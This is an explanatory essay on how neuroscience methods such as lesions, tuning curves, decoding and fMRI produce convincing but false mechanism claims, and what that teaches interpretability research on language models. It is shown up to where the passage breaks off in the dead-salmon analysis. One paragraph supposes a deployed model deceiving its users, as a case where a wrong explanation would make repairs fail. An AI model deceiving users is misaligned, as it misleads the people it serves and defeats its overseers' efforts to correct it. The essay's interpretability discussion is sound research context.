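# False mechanism stories in neuroscience and what they teach neural-network interpretability

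## How mechanisms are inferred in brains and in neural networks

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both try to establish mechanism claims, which are statements that certain parts of a system, working in a certain way, produce a certain behaviour. Neuroscientists study brains, while interpretability researchers study trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition. Interpretability researchers work mainly by measuring and changing a network's internal activity.

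A claim about a mechanism can be convincing and false even when it comes from accepted methods. Using such methods, researchers have found transistors in a microprocessor that each appeared to serve a single video game, and a dead salmon that appeared to respond to photographs. Many neuroscientists have also inferred people's mental processes from which brain regions were active. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that interpretability, the younger field, has developed in much the same way as neuroscience. Researchers in both fields began with single units that responded to something recognisable, such as a face or an object, and only later worked out how much the system's behaviour depended on those units.

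### What a mechanism claim asserts

Philosophers of science broadly agree on a minimal definition of a mechanism, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). A mechanism consists of parts whose actions and interactions produce a phenomenon. Anyone who claims to have found one is therefore making claims about which parts matter, what each one does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour.

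A correlation or a successful prediction does not commit anyone to a claim about mechanism. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not help cause it. A drop in air pressure moves the needle and also brings the weather, so jamming the needle would not prevent the storm. The distinction matters in practice because someone who knows which parts produce a behaviour, and how, has some idea of how to change it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, count this support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations.

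A mechanism claim can also be false when every measurement behind it is right. The psychologist Richard Gregory gave an example in an interview for the online archive Web of Stories. Removing a component from a radio may make the radio howl, but that doesn't show that the component was a howl suppressor. The removal creates a different system, in which the other parts work under changed conditions, and this new system produces the howl. Gregory thought that neurologists often made the same mistake about brain damage. He thought brain imaging raised the same problem, because seeing a region become more active during a task doesn't show how that activity relates to what the whole brain is doing.

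Philosophers distinguish a "how-possibly" account, which describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, from a "how-actually" account, which describes the ones that do. The howl suppressor is a how-possibly account. It fits the data, but several incompatible accounts usually do, so it is a mistake to accept it before ruling out the others.

### Evidence from brains

In both neuroscience and neural-network interpretability, researchers gather evidence about mechanisms by recording the activity of parts, decoding information from that activity, and intervening on the parts to see what changes.

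The most direct way to record a nerve cell's activity is to place an electrode beside it and detect each electrical impulse. An experimenter might show an animal bars at different angles and count the impulses at each angle. The plot of response against angle is called a tuning curve. The curve is precise, but it covers only one cell among very many, and only the property the experimenter chose to vary.

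Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain without surgery, but it shows little detail because it measures activity in small volumes called voxels. According to *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, a typical voxel measures 2 to 4 millimetres on each side, and a cubic millimetre of the brain's grey matter holds roughly 50,000 neurons. One voxel of grey matter therefore pools roughly 400,000 to 3.2 million neurons. *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity*, which used recordings of single neurons in a macaque during scanning, reports that distinct groups of neurons influenced the fMRI signal differently.

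An fMRI scanner tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. Active neurons use more oxygen, but the blood supply normally rises by more than they need, and the surplus oxygen strengthens the signal. Researchers therefore usually interpret a stronger signal as more activity. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in 40 volunteers who did mental arithmetic and recalled events from their own lives. The study measured blood flow as well as the ordinary signal, and estimated how much oxygen the tissue took up. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant change in signal, oxygen use had moved in the opposite direction. This is possible under a standard model of the signal. If oxygen use rises by 23% and blood flow by only about 5%, the signal falls by 1.3% even though the tissue is working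 harder. The 40% figure may change, because the study calculated oxygen use from several MRI measurements rather than with radioactive tracers, the more invasive gold standard. Even so, the sign of an fMRI response is a less reliable guide to neural activity than its routine use implies.

To decode recordings like these, researchers train a classifier to guess, from the pattern of activity across many neurons or voxels, what a person was looking at or which task an animal was doing. Decoding can pick up information that tuning curves miss. Hu and colleagues describe work on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode the details of a task after excluding every cell that was individually selective for those details. But successful decoding shows only that a classifier can extract the information from the activity. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers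 could decode the category of an object from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those activity patterns predicted how people went on to categorise the object.

To learn what a process in the brain depends on, investigators have to disturb the brain or study one that is already disturbed. A lesion is damage to a part of the brain, or its removal. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* uses the best-known case, the patient H.M., as its example. He lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Brenda Milner and colleagues studied him, and the case led to the inference that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring memories. Imaging alone could not have supported that inference, because it shows what accompanies a process and not what the process depends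 on. Lesion studies also have limits. Patients do not receive their lesions at random, and an earlier small stroke or an existing impairment may account for some of what the investigator sees. And even when damage to one structure is enough to impair a process, *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* cautions that damage elsewhere may have the same effect.

Experiments on the zebra finch raise a problem similar to that of Gregory's radio. When experimenters briefly silence one of the bird's song regions, its singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the same region, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, which have time to settle after a permanent lesion. An experimenter who saw only the first result would have concluded that the bird cannot sing without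 the region.

### Evidence from language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its developers design the training process but not the mechanisms that training produces. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand these mechanisms either.

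The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and artificial neurons then process each token's list separately. An artificial neuron is much simpler than a biological one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Heads and neurons read from the token's list and add their results back to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the list as a shared communication channel. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, differ for every text.

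Researchers can read every activation exactly and overwrite any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Complete access does not amount to an explanation, however, and the individual neurons are a poor place to start, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations, a pattern spread over many neurons. A feature is a direction or unit that researchers take to represent something. (Williams and colleagues warn that people in the field also use the word for the thing represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and advise keeping the two apart.)

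The sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite an activation pattern *x* as a sum

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

in which each *d* is a direction from a large fixed dictionary and each *f* is the strength of that feature on the current input. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sizes of the *f*s, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a label. The reconstruction is never perfect. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features in place of GPT-4's own activations, the model predicted text only as well as one with a tenth of its training compute. The dictionary also depends on the data behind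 it. Autoencoders that had learned from general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, and ones that had learned from chat transcripts had it.

Probing works in the other direction, from a concept to the activations. A researcher picks a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, collects many labelled sentences, and trains a simple classifier to predict the property from the network's activations. This is the same method as decoding in neuroscience, and it has the same limit. A probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses for other methods to confirm.

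Those other methods are mostly interventions. In an ablation, the researcher replaces a part's activity with zero, its average, or its value on some other input, and measures how the output changes. Lesion studies use the same logic, and *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applied it to an artificial network to learn about causal inference in brains. An ablation is cleaner than a lesion because the researcher can undo it and repeat it on exactly the same input. But when an attention head is ablated, later parts of the network can make up for some of the damage, by an amount that varies from input to input, so a small effect does not prove that the head was doing little.

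Activation patching copies a part's activity from one run of the network into another. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the Italy prompt and stores the activations, then runs the France prompt and replaces one part's activation with the stored value. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that part carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test does not detect information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

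By repeating this patching across many parts, researchers assemble a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that they claim carries out the behaviour. Inferring a circuit from patches requires further assumptions, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists: that the chosen parts cover all the causal pathways, that the patch has not activated a dormant pathway, and that the output measure captures the property of interest. The paper gives the example of a well-known circuit in the small language model GPT-2. The researchers who discovered that circuit did not state whether it included all the causal pathways.

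Activation patching has no close equivalent in work on brains. The other methods pair off fairly well.

| In brains | In neural networks | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Ablation | The behaviour changes when the part is missing | What the part does in the intact system |
| Tuning curve | Feature label | The unit responds more to one property than to the others tried | What else it responds to, and whether the response affects behaviour |
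| Decoding | Probe | The activity contains information about the property | Whether the system uses that information |

### Three levels of description

Even a correct result answers only some of the questions about a system. The neuroscientist David Marr sorted these questions into three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it applies certain steps to certain symbols. For example, it might take decimal digits, start with the rightmost column and carry when a sum passes nine. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits perform these steps.

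Knowing what a system computes does not establish which procedure it uses, and knowing the procedure does not establish what hardware runs it. A cash register could add in decimal or binary, and either procedure could run on gears or chips. Sharkey and colleagues mention a less obvious case, a small neural network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might do this with ordinary carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a quantity into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and they could not have identified it from the network's correct answers alone.

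He and colleagues give an example of a claim about a language model at each level. A computational claim is that the model can complete sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim is that it first locates the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. An implementation claim is that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. Lesions and ablations by themselves yield implementation claims, often incomplete ones. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, object that many interpretability studies stop after locating a part with a causal effect, without specifying what operation the part performs. They add that cognitive neuroscientists have often done the same.

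The gap matters most when someone has to fix a model that misbehaves. Suppose a model in public use has deceived its users. Investigators will want to know what triggers the deception, how the model represents the truth and departs from it, and which heads or layers are involved. They will then retrain, edit or disable the parts they think are responsible. If their explanation is false, they will change the wrong part. The deception may continue, the edit may damage something that worked, and the investigators may believe they have solved the problem. Vilas and colleagues describe a milder case from research on how models recall facts. Researchers had located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model, and the obvious way to change a fact was to edit those layers. A later study showed that finding the information there did not mean an edit there would work. Vilas and colleagues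 suspect the researchers had misdescribed what the layers do, because nobody had yet set out each step the model takes from question to answer.

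## Neuroscience methods tested on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists may never discover that their explanation of a brain is wrong, because nobody has the correct explanation to check it against. One remedy is to try the same methods on a machine that engineers already understand. Lazebnik (2002), who studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, did this as a thought experiment in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis, but they seemed to understand it less as they collected more facts. A mathematics teacher had once advised Lazebnik to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so Lazebnik imagined a team of biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

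The biologists get a large supply of working radios and remove the parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and examine the ones that go wrong. One of them finds that the music stops without a certain wire, which leads to a long extendable object they name the Most Important Component. A graduate student elsewhere then shows that some radios play without this object but need a graphite one, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody finds a switch that determines which object a radio needs. The objects are antennas for different wavebands, as an engineer would have recognised.

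The biologists' observations are all correct, and Lazebnik points out that their catalogue is even enough to repair a radio if one part has visibly burnt out. But a radio may also fail because several adjustable parts are out of tune, even though every part looks normal and every connection is in place. An engineer can still find the fault by knowing what standard groups of components do and using a circuit diagram that gives each component's value. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story about a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. In the few where only the display is faulty, the damage overlaps at the video card. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but still doesn't know how the card produces a picture.

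### A chip with a known answer

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) was inspired by Lazebnik's essay and turned its thought experiment into a real one. It used the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor. The Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Computer System ran on this chip or a virtually identical version. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. Each transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage at one of them turns it on or off. From the wiring, the group wrote a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor at every moment, a more complete record than neuroscientists have of any brain.

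Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each, which produced more than 250 frames per game. The chip only started each game up. Nobody played, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware that reads the joystick.

Engineers know exactly how the chip does this. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a circuit called the decoder converts it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on and off. If the instruction is to add two numbers held in registers (stores of eight bits each), the decoder connects the registers to the arithmetic unit, which adds the numbers. The processor then stores the result and fetches the next instruction, and it repeats this cycle throughout the game.

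The arithmetic unit adds binary numbers column by column, as a person adds decimal numbers on paper. For each column, a circuit called a full adder takes one bit from each number and any carry from the column to its right. It outputs one bit of the answer and passes any carry to the left. Each full adder consists of a few logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience methods would lead anyone to a description like this, which identifies the modules, their parts, and what each one does to its inputs.

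### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

For their version of a lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in turn and tried to start each game. They counted a game as working if the chip drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The printed counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 transistors that each stopped only one game look like the most interesting result. In an interview quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas imagined a neuroscientist hailing some of them as the Donkey Kong transistors, the source of Mario's "aggression type impulse to fight with this ape".

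An invented example shows how a transistor could get that name. Disabling one transistor in the arithmetic unit makes the adder lose the carry from the fourth column to the fifth. (Jonas and Kording do name full adders as the kind of circuit these transistors belong to.) In binary, 9 is 1001, and 9 plus 9 is 10010, or 18. The leading 1 is the carry out of the fourth column, so without it the adder returns 00010, or 2. The damaged adder still gets 7 for 5 plus 2, because that sum needs no carry there.

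Suppose Donkey Kong adds 9 and 9 during start-up to compute the memory address of its next piece of data. With the transistor disabled, the processor reads from the wrong address and the game never draws a frame. Space Invaders and Pitfall add only numbers that don't need that carry, so they start normally. The lesion study then lists the transistor as necessary only for Donkey Kong.

Disabling the transistor does cause Donkey Kong to fail, and because the simulation has no randomness, the same failure will occur every time. But the transistor helps add two bits in all the games, so it is wrong to infer that it has a function specific to Donkey Kong. Donkey Kong differs only in supplying numbers for which that help makes a difference before the first frame.

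The label therefore depends on which games the experimenters chose and how long they watched. If they had included a fourth game that needed the carry, the transistor would no longer have counted as specific to Donkey Kong. Pitfall might also have failed if they had let it run for another minute. Jonas and Kording thought the finding unlikely to generalise to other games. An engineer who cut the transistor to disable only Donkey Kong would also make the processor sometimes add wrongly.

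The same caution applies to the 1,565 transistors with no effect. All three games still reached their first frame when any one of these transistors wasn't working normally. Some of them may matter only later in a game, or in programs that use instructions these games don't.

The type of damage matters as well. Jonas and Kording write of removing transistors, but they actually forced each one's input high, which left the switch permanently on. A switch stuck on may hold a wire at the wrong voltage all the time, while a missing switch can never change the wire's voltage when it should. Switching every transistor permanently off might have produced a different list of 186. (Researchers who ablate part of a language model face a similar choice when they decide what to put in place of its activity.)

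The effect of disturbing a transistor also depends on when the disturbance happens. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) disturbed single transistors in the same simulated chip at chosen moments and recorded which others changed within half a clock tick. Disturbing transistor 452 changed many others at one moment, but only a few or almost none at two earlier moments. Disturbing transistor 134 changed no others, although its wires were intact. A single lesion result therefore averages over or misses effects that come and go as the program runs.

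### Transistors tuned to the brightness of the screen

To draw tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switches from off to on like a neuron's impulses. Whenever the chip sent a pixel to the screen, they recorded the pixel's luminance, or brightness, and counted how often the transistor had switched on in the preceding 100 timesteps of the simulation. They then plotted the average count for each luminance. They used Space Invaders, which had the most even spread of luminance values, though each game outputs only a few distinct colours.

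A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had tuning curves with a single peak, like a visual neuron that responds most to bars at one angle, and others had more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording sorted the two kinds by eye and presented five examples. They knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors was directly related to the luminance of the pixel about to be drawn.

Jonas and Kording suggest that the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. Their suggestion is easiest to follow with a little arithmetic. Suppose that in each stage *s* of the game a transistor switches on at an average rate *r*(*s*), whatever the brightness of the pixel. Its tuning curve, the average rate for pixels of luminance *L*, is then

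*r*(*L*) = the sum over all stages of *P*(*s* | *L*) × *r*(*s*)

where *P*(*s* | *L*) is the share of pixels with luminance *L* that the chip drew during stage *s*. Luminance has no influence on *r*(*s*), but it still affects the result through the shares.

Suppose the transistor switches on 10 times per 100 timesteps while the game sets up its memory, and 40 times while it draws moving objects. If 90% of dark pixels come from the set-up stage, the average for dark pixels is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13. If only 20% of bright pixels come from that stage, the average for bright pixels is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 34. The transistor appears tuned to bright pixels, although it would have behaved the same if the programmers had swapped the colours.

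The same could happen in an animal experiment. If a monkey always sees the bright picture near the end of a trial, just before a drink of juice, a neuron that responds to the approach of juice will seem to respond to brightness. A larger recording would not help, because brightness and stage would still overlap in it. The experimenter has to separate the two, either by comparing brightness levels within one stage or by changing the picture while leaving the rest of the program alone. Jonas and Kording report neither test, so their explanation of the tuning is still a how-possibly account, though a likely one.

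Even genuine tuning would not establish a neuron's role in a computation. Jonas and Kording note that a neuron can be tuned to a quantity whether it computes that quantity, supplies something needed to compute it, or receives the result.

### Wiring, rhythms and components

Other analyses in the study used the wiring diagram or the activity of many transistors at once. Several revealed something true about the chip, but none came close to explaining how it computes.

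In earlier work, Jonas and Kording developed an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections, and applied it to the part of the chip that holds three of the registers. One type contained clock-driven transistors that hold stored bits. Two others were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled the flow of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. The types reflect real differences in what the transistors do, but the word "type" is misleading because all the transistors are physically the same. A list of types also doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

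They also averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors across small regions of the chip. This roughly mimics a local field potential, the combined electrical activity of many nearby neurons that an electrode picks up. The results looked much like brain recordings. Slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones, roughly following a mathematical relation that some neuroscientists take as a sign that a brain is poised between order and disorder. Each region also had its own rhythms. Researchers have proposed that such rhythms help brain regions compute and communicate, but in the chip they were a by-product of repetitive computation and carried no messages.

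Jonas and Kording found little or no correlation between most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors, which would suggest that the transistors act independently. But assuming independence gave badly wrong predictions of how often many transistors would switch together. Neuroscientists had reported the same combination of weak correlation between pairs and strong coordination in the group, and often took it as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip produced it too, even though its transistors interact in a very simple way.

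To find out which regions influence which, Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, a method that many neuroscientists apply to this kind of signal. It compares two predictions of the activity in a region *Y*. One uses only the past of *Y*:

*Y*(*t*) = *a*₁*Y*(*t*−1) + *a*₂*Y*(*t*−2) + … + error

and the other also uses the past of a region *X*:

*Y*(*t*) = *a*₁*Y*(*t*−1) + … + *b*₁*X*(*t*−1) + *b*₂*X*(*t*−2) + … + error

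If the second prediction is reliably better, *X* is said to Granger-cause *Y*. Despite the name, the test shows only that *X* helps predict *Y*. Barometer readings would pass as a cause of storms unless the analysis also included air pressure. Jonas and Kording used a version that accounts for the other recorded regions, which reduces this problem but can't remove it when an important influence wasn't recorded.

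Part of the resulting map was right. The method found that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But it also found communication between two parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, although the two parts decode independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. The true and false arrows look alike, which is a problem for neuroscientists. Jonas and Kording could tell them apart only because they already knew how the processor works.

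The last analysis summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors with a handful of patterns. It starts from a large table *X*, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes as close to it as possible:

*X* ≈ *W* × *H*

*H* records how each pattern rises and falls over time, and *W* records how strongly each transistor takes part in each pattern. Neither may contain negative numbers, so the method is called non-negative matrix factorisation. The analyst must choose the number of patterns in advance. Jonas and Kording chose six because they "found by hand" that six gave the most interpretable results.

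Jonas and Kording then compared the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the chip's clock, which has two alternating phases, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The comparison involved 150 pairings, and they presented the ones easiest to interpret. Selecting matches this way does little harm when the list of signals comes from the chip's design. In a brain, the researcher has only a list of things that the brain might plausibly represent, so choosing the number of patterns that gives the most sensible matches will favour whatever the researcher already expected. Even the correct matches revealed little about the computation. For example, the clock keeps the processor's parts in step, but detecting it doesn't show what those parts do.

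### How far a chip resembles a brain

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some in the audience said they had had the same idea ten years earlier, while others complained that the analogy went too far and attacked a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the paper made explicit what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the chip to exact specifications. A brain also responds differently to the same situation at different times, has spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewires itself whenever it learns.

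Jonas and Kording acknowledge these differences. They warn against generalising from processors to brains and describe their study as a check on the "naïve use" of the methods. But a difference between chips and brains is a defence of a method only if it caused the method to fail on the chip. The false tuning curves came from an overlap between brightness and stages of the game. That kind of overlap can arise in any experiment where two things change together, whether or not anyone designed the system. Spare circuits don't make the lesion method more reliable either, because they can hide the work that a damaged part normally does.

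A better objection is that the chip is brittle. In nearly half the cases, one faulty transistor prevented every game from starting, and the test could register only success or failure. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, contrasts this with an experiment on larval zebrafish by Vladimirov and colleagues. They recorded nearly all the neurons in the fish's brain while it swam against a simulated current, then used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons with similar tuning. Some fish swam less vigorously, as the researchers had expected, but after damage to an area thought to be important for swimming, fish swam more often. Graded results like these contain more information than a crash, so lesions may well reveal more about a fish than about a chip. The experiment also gives some support to Jonas and Kording, because the neurons' tuning was a poor predictor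 of what happened when they were destroyed.

SelfAwarePatterns objected to using a game as the test. The 6502 can run any program, so its basic abilities are to add, compare, store and retrieve, and a game is several levels removed from those. The blogger likened testing a lesion with Donkey Kong to testing a brain-damaged patient on Donkey Kong and nothing else. The blogger also argued that brains are organised differently from general-purpose computers. Damage to a particular region of a person's brain often removes a particular ability, which suggests that evolution built many abilities into the tissue itself rather than leaving them to something like software. One reader added that if a computer were simulating a neural network, the counterpart of a neuron would be a node in the simulation. A transistor helps simulate every node, so breaking one would be more like removing a gene from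 every neuron in a brain.

This argument weakens the comparison between transistors and neurons. It gives a reason to think that "damage here impairs face recognition" is more often informative about a brain than "damage here stops Donkey Kong" is about a chip. But a specific deficit still doesn't prove that the damaged part is specialised. A patient who fails one test out of three may have lost a general ability that only that test required, just as Donkey Kong may be the only game that needs a particular carry. Neuroscientists would have to rule this out with other tasks.

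Jonas and Kording agree that their tasks were poor. They write that the lesions could have been more meaningful if they had made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. They decided against this because neuroscientists have no equivalent task. Even a simple laboratory task engages attention, perception and movement together. They also point out that they recorded only the start of each game, so many of the chip's abilities did not appear in the data. They add that converting the on and off states of transistors into impulses may have distorted the results.

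### Experiments that recover more

In the slides for a talk by Kording, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, Kording and Jonas go through the analyses again and suggest what each would need in order to work. For the lesion study, they propose replacing the games with targeted instructions and choosing interventions that affect only a few other parts. For tuning curves, they would run many programs and relate each transistor's activity to the instructions being carried out instead of to the picture on the screen. The factorisation would need far more varied activity and a method that can handle non-linear relations. Sorting the transistors by their connections would need an algorithm that looks for groups within groups. For the regional rhythms and Granger causality, their answer is "No idea!"

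Control over the program makes a large difference, as computer security researchers have shown. They often have to investigate processors whose makers keep the design secret, so they write small test programs and measure how the chip responds. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work with a team of AI agents that plan an experiment, write the test program, run it and use the result to improve the next one. On two commercial processor designs and one simulated processor, all much more recent than the 6502, the system identified properties of the hidden design from external measurements, without recording any transistors. It looked for particular properties relevant to security and did not reconstruct a whole chip.

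People also learn more from a wiring diagram when they know what to look for. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) covers methods, some of them older than Jonas and Kording's study, for finding modules in an unlabelled list of a chip's logic gates. It also covers methods for identifying groups of wires that carry the bits of a single number. Engineers can write such methods because they know that chips contain things like adders, and what an adder's wiring can look like. Jonas and Kording themselves remarked that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor contained them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the 6502 study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, and that more data could not have replaced such a theory.

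Jonas and Kording wrote that current analytic approaches may fall short however much data neuroscientists collect. But the engineers' success suggests that the data from the chip were good enough, and that the analyses failed because nobody was using them to look for anything specific. Neuroscientists have no textbook of the brain's standard parts, and a theory taken from engineering could make matters worse if it led them to think they had found adders in a system that has none.

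Benster describes how an experimenter could work upwards from single transistors without such a textbook. The experimenter would vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and then with circuits the size of an adder. The wiring diagram would show how the circuits fit together. To do this, the experimenter must be able to set the inputs of each small circuit and read its outputs, and must know which transistors belong together. Benster concedes that nobody knows what the corresponding modules of a brain are, or whether it has any.

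Wang and Kording made progress on a smaller problem, inferring which transistors influence which others from their activity. They first identified the true links by disturbing every transistor that behaved differently from the rest, 320 times over the course of a game. In the first stretch of activity, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs had a link. They then trained a neural network to recognise links in recordings from one half of the chip and tested it on the other half, at times it had not seen.

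They scored each method by its average precision, which is 1 if the method ranks every true link above every false one. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of pairs that have a link, which is close to zero here. On Donkey Kong, ordinary correlation and Granger causality both scored 0.13, and the trained network scored 0.48. Although it had trained only on Donkey Kong, the network scored 0.44 on Pitfall and 0.49 on Space Invaders. Wang and Kording also report a more common score, on which even Granger causality reached 0.81 out of 1. Methods get credit on that score for rejecting the thousands of pairs that obviously have no link, so a researcher who relied on it would have thought Granger causality was doing well.

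A score of 0.48 still means many mistakes, and a list of links falls far short of describing the chip in terms of registers and adders. The approach also needs a large set of correct answers from the same kind of system. Wang and Kording could get one by disturbing a simulated chip as often as they liked, but nobody has such a set for most of the brain.

### Trying methods on systems with known workings

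The study's more lasting contribution may be its proposal that neuroscientists routinely test their methods this way. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the circular problem they otherwise face. They need the right data to tell whether a new analysis works, but they need a working analysis to tell whether the data are worth collecting. A processor avoids this problem because researchers can collect unlimited data from it and already know the right answer. Jonas and Kording call it a sieve for ideas, reasoning that a good method for understanding brains ought to work on a chip as well.

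*Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) takes up the proposal for research on tinnitus, the perception of sound when there is none, and suggests that even trivial systems would be useful if researchers fully understood them. A test also needs an agreed standard of success, a difficulty that Lazebnik's radio and the 6502 both raise. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) addresses this difficulty by arguing that an adequate account of a circuit must preserve how the circuit computes its function (Marr's algorithmic level), not just which output follows from which input.

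Testing a method on a system that is already understood is a better way to show that the method fails than that it works. If an analysis finds tuning to brightness in transistors that have nothing directly to do with brightness, similar tuning curves are weak evidence in any system, unless the researcher can show that the cause of the error is absent there. Success on the chip is harder to generalize. The engineers' methods for finding modules work because people design chips from a fairly small stock of parts, and Jonas and Kording warn that researchers who develop methods on a processor must take care not to fit them too closely to it. They mention artificial neural networks as another man-made system that scientists are trying to reverse engineer, but an ordinary trained network can't serve as the same kind of test, because its makers don't have a circuit diagram of what it learned.

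## The dead salmon and the correction for many tests

Researchers can test a method on a system they don't fully understand if they know something the system cannot do. A null model is a system or dataset that lacks the claimed mechanism, and researchers analyse it in the same way as the real one. If they still find the mechanism, the analysis is at fault. The best-known null model in neuroscience is the dead salmon in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2010). The researchers showed it photographs of people while it lay in an fMRI scanner, and a common form of analysis found active voxels in its brain.

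### From the fish market to the result

In 2005 Craig Bennett and others at Dartmouth College were developing scanning procedures and needed objects to practise on. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, they wanted something with clearly distinct tissues, such as fat, bone and muscle. They had already tried a pumpkin and a dead bird when Bennett bought a whole salmon. Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* reports that the fish was in the scanner an hour later.

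The team then ran the salmon through a complete experiment designed for people. Each photograph showed people in a social situation, and the researchers asked the salmon what emotion the person in it must be feeling. They showed four photographs for 2.5 seconds each, left a rest of 12 seconds, and did this 12 times, for 48 photographs in all. Every 2.5 seconds the scanner recorded an image volume, which is a complete set of voxels. It recorded 140 of them in 5.8 minutes. (These numbers come from the 2010 paper. Bennett, Baird and colleagues' 2009 poster on the same scan gives 15 photographs of ten seconds each. Both versions alternate 10 seconds of pictures with 12 seconds of rest, and the argument doesn't depend on the number of photographs.)

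For each voxel, the researchers fitted the measurements with an equation of the form

signal = baseline + *b* × (expected response to the photographs) + noise

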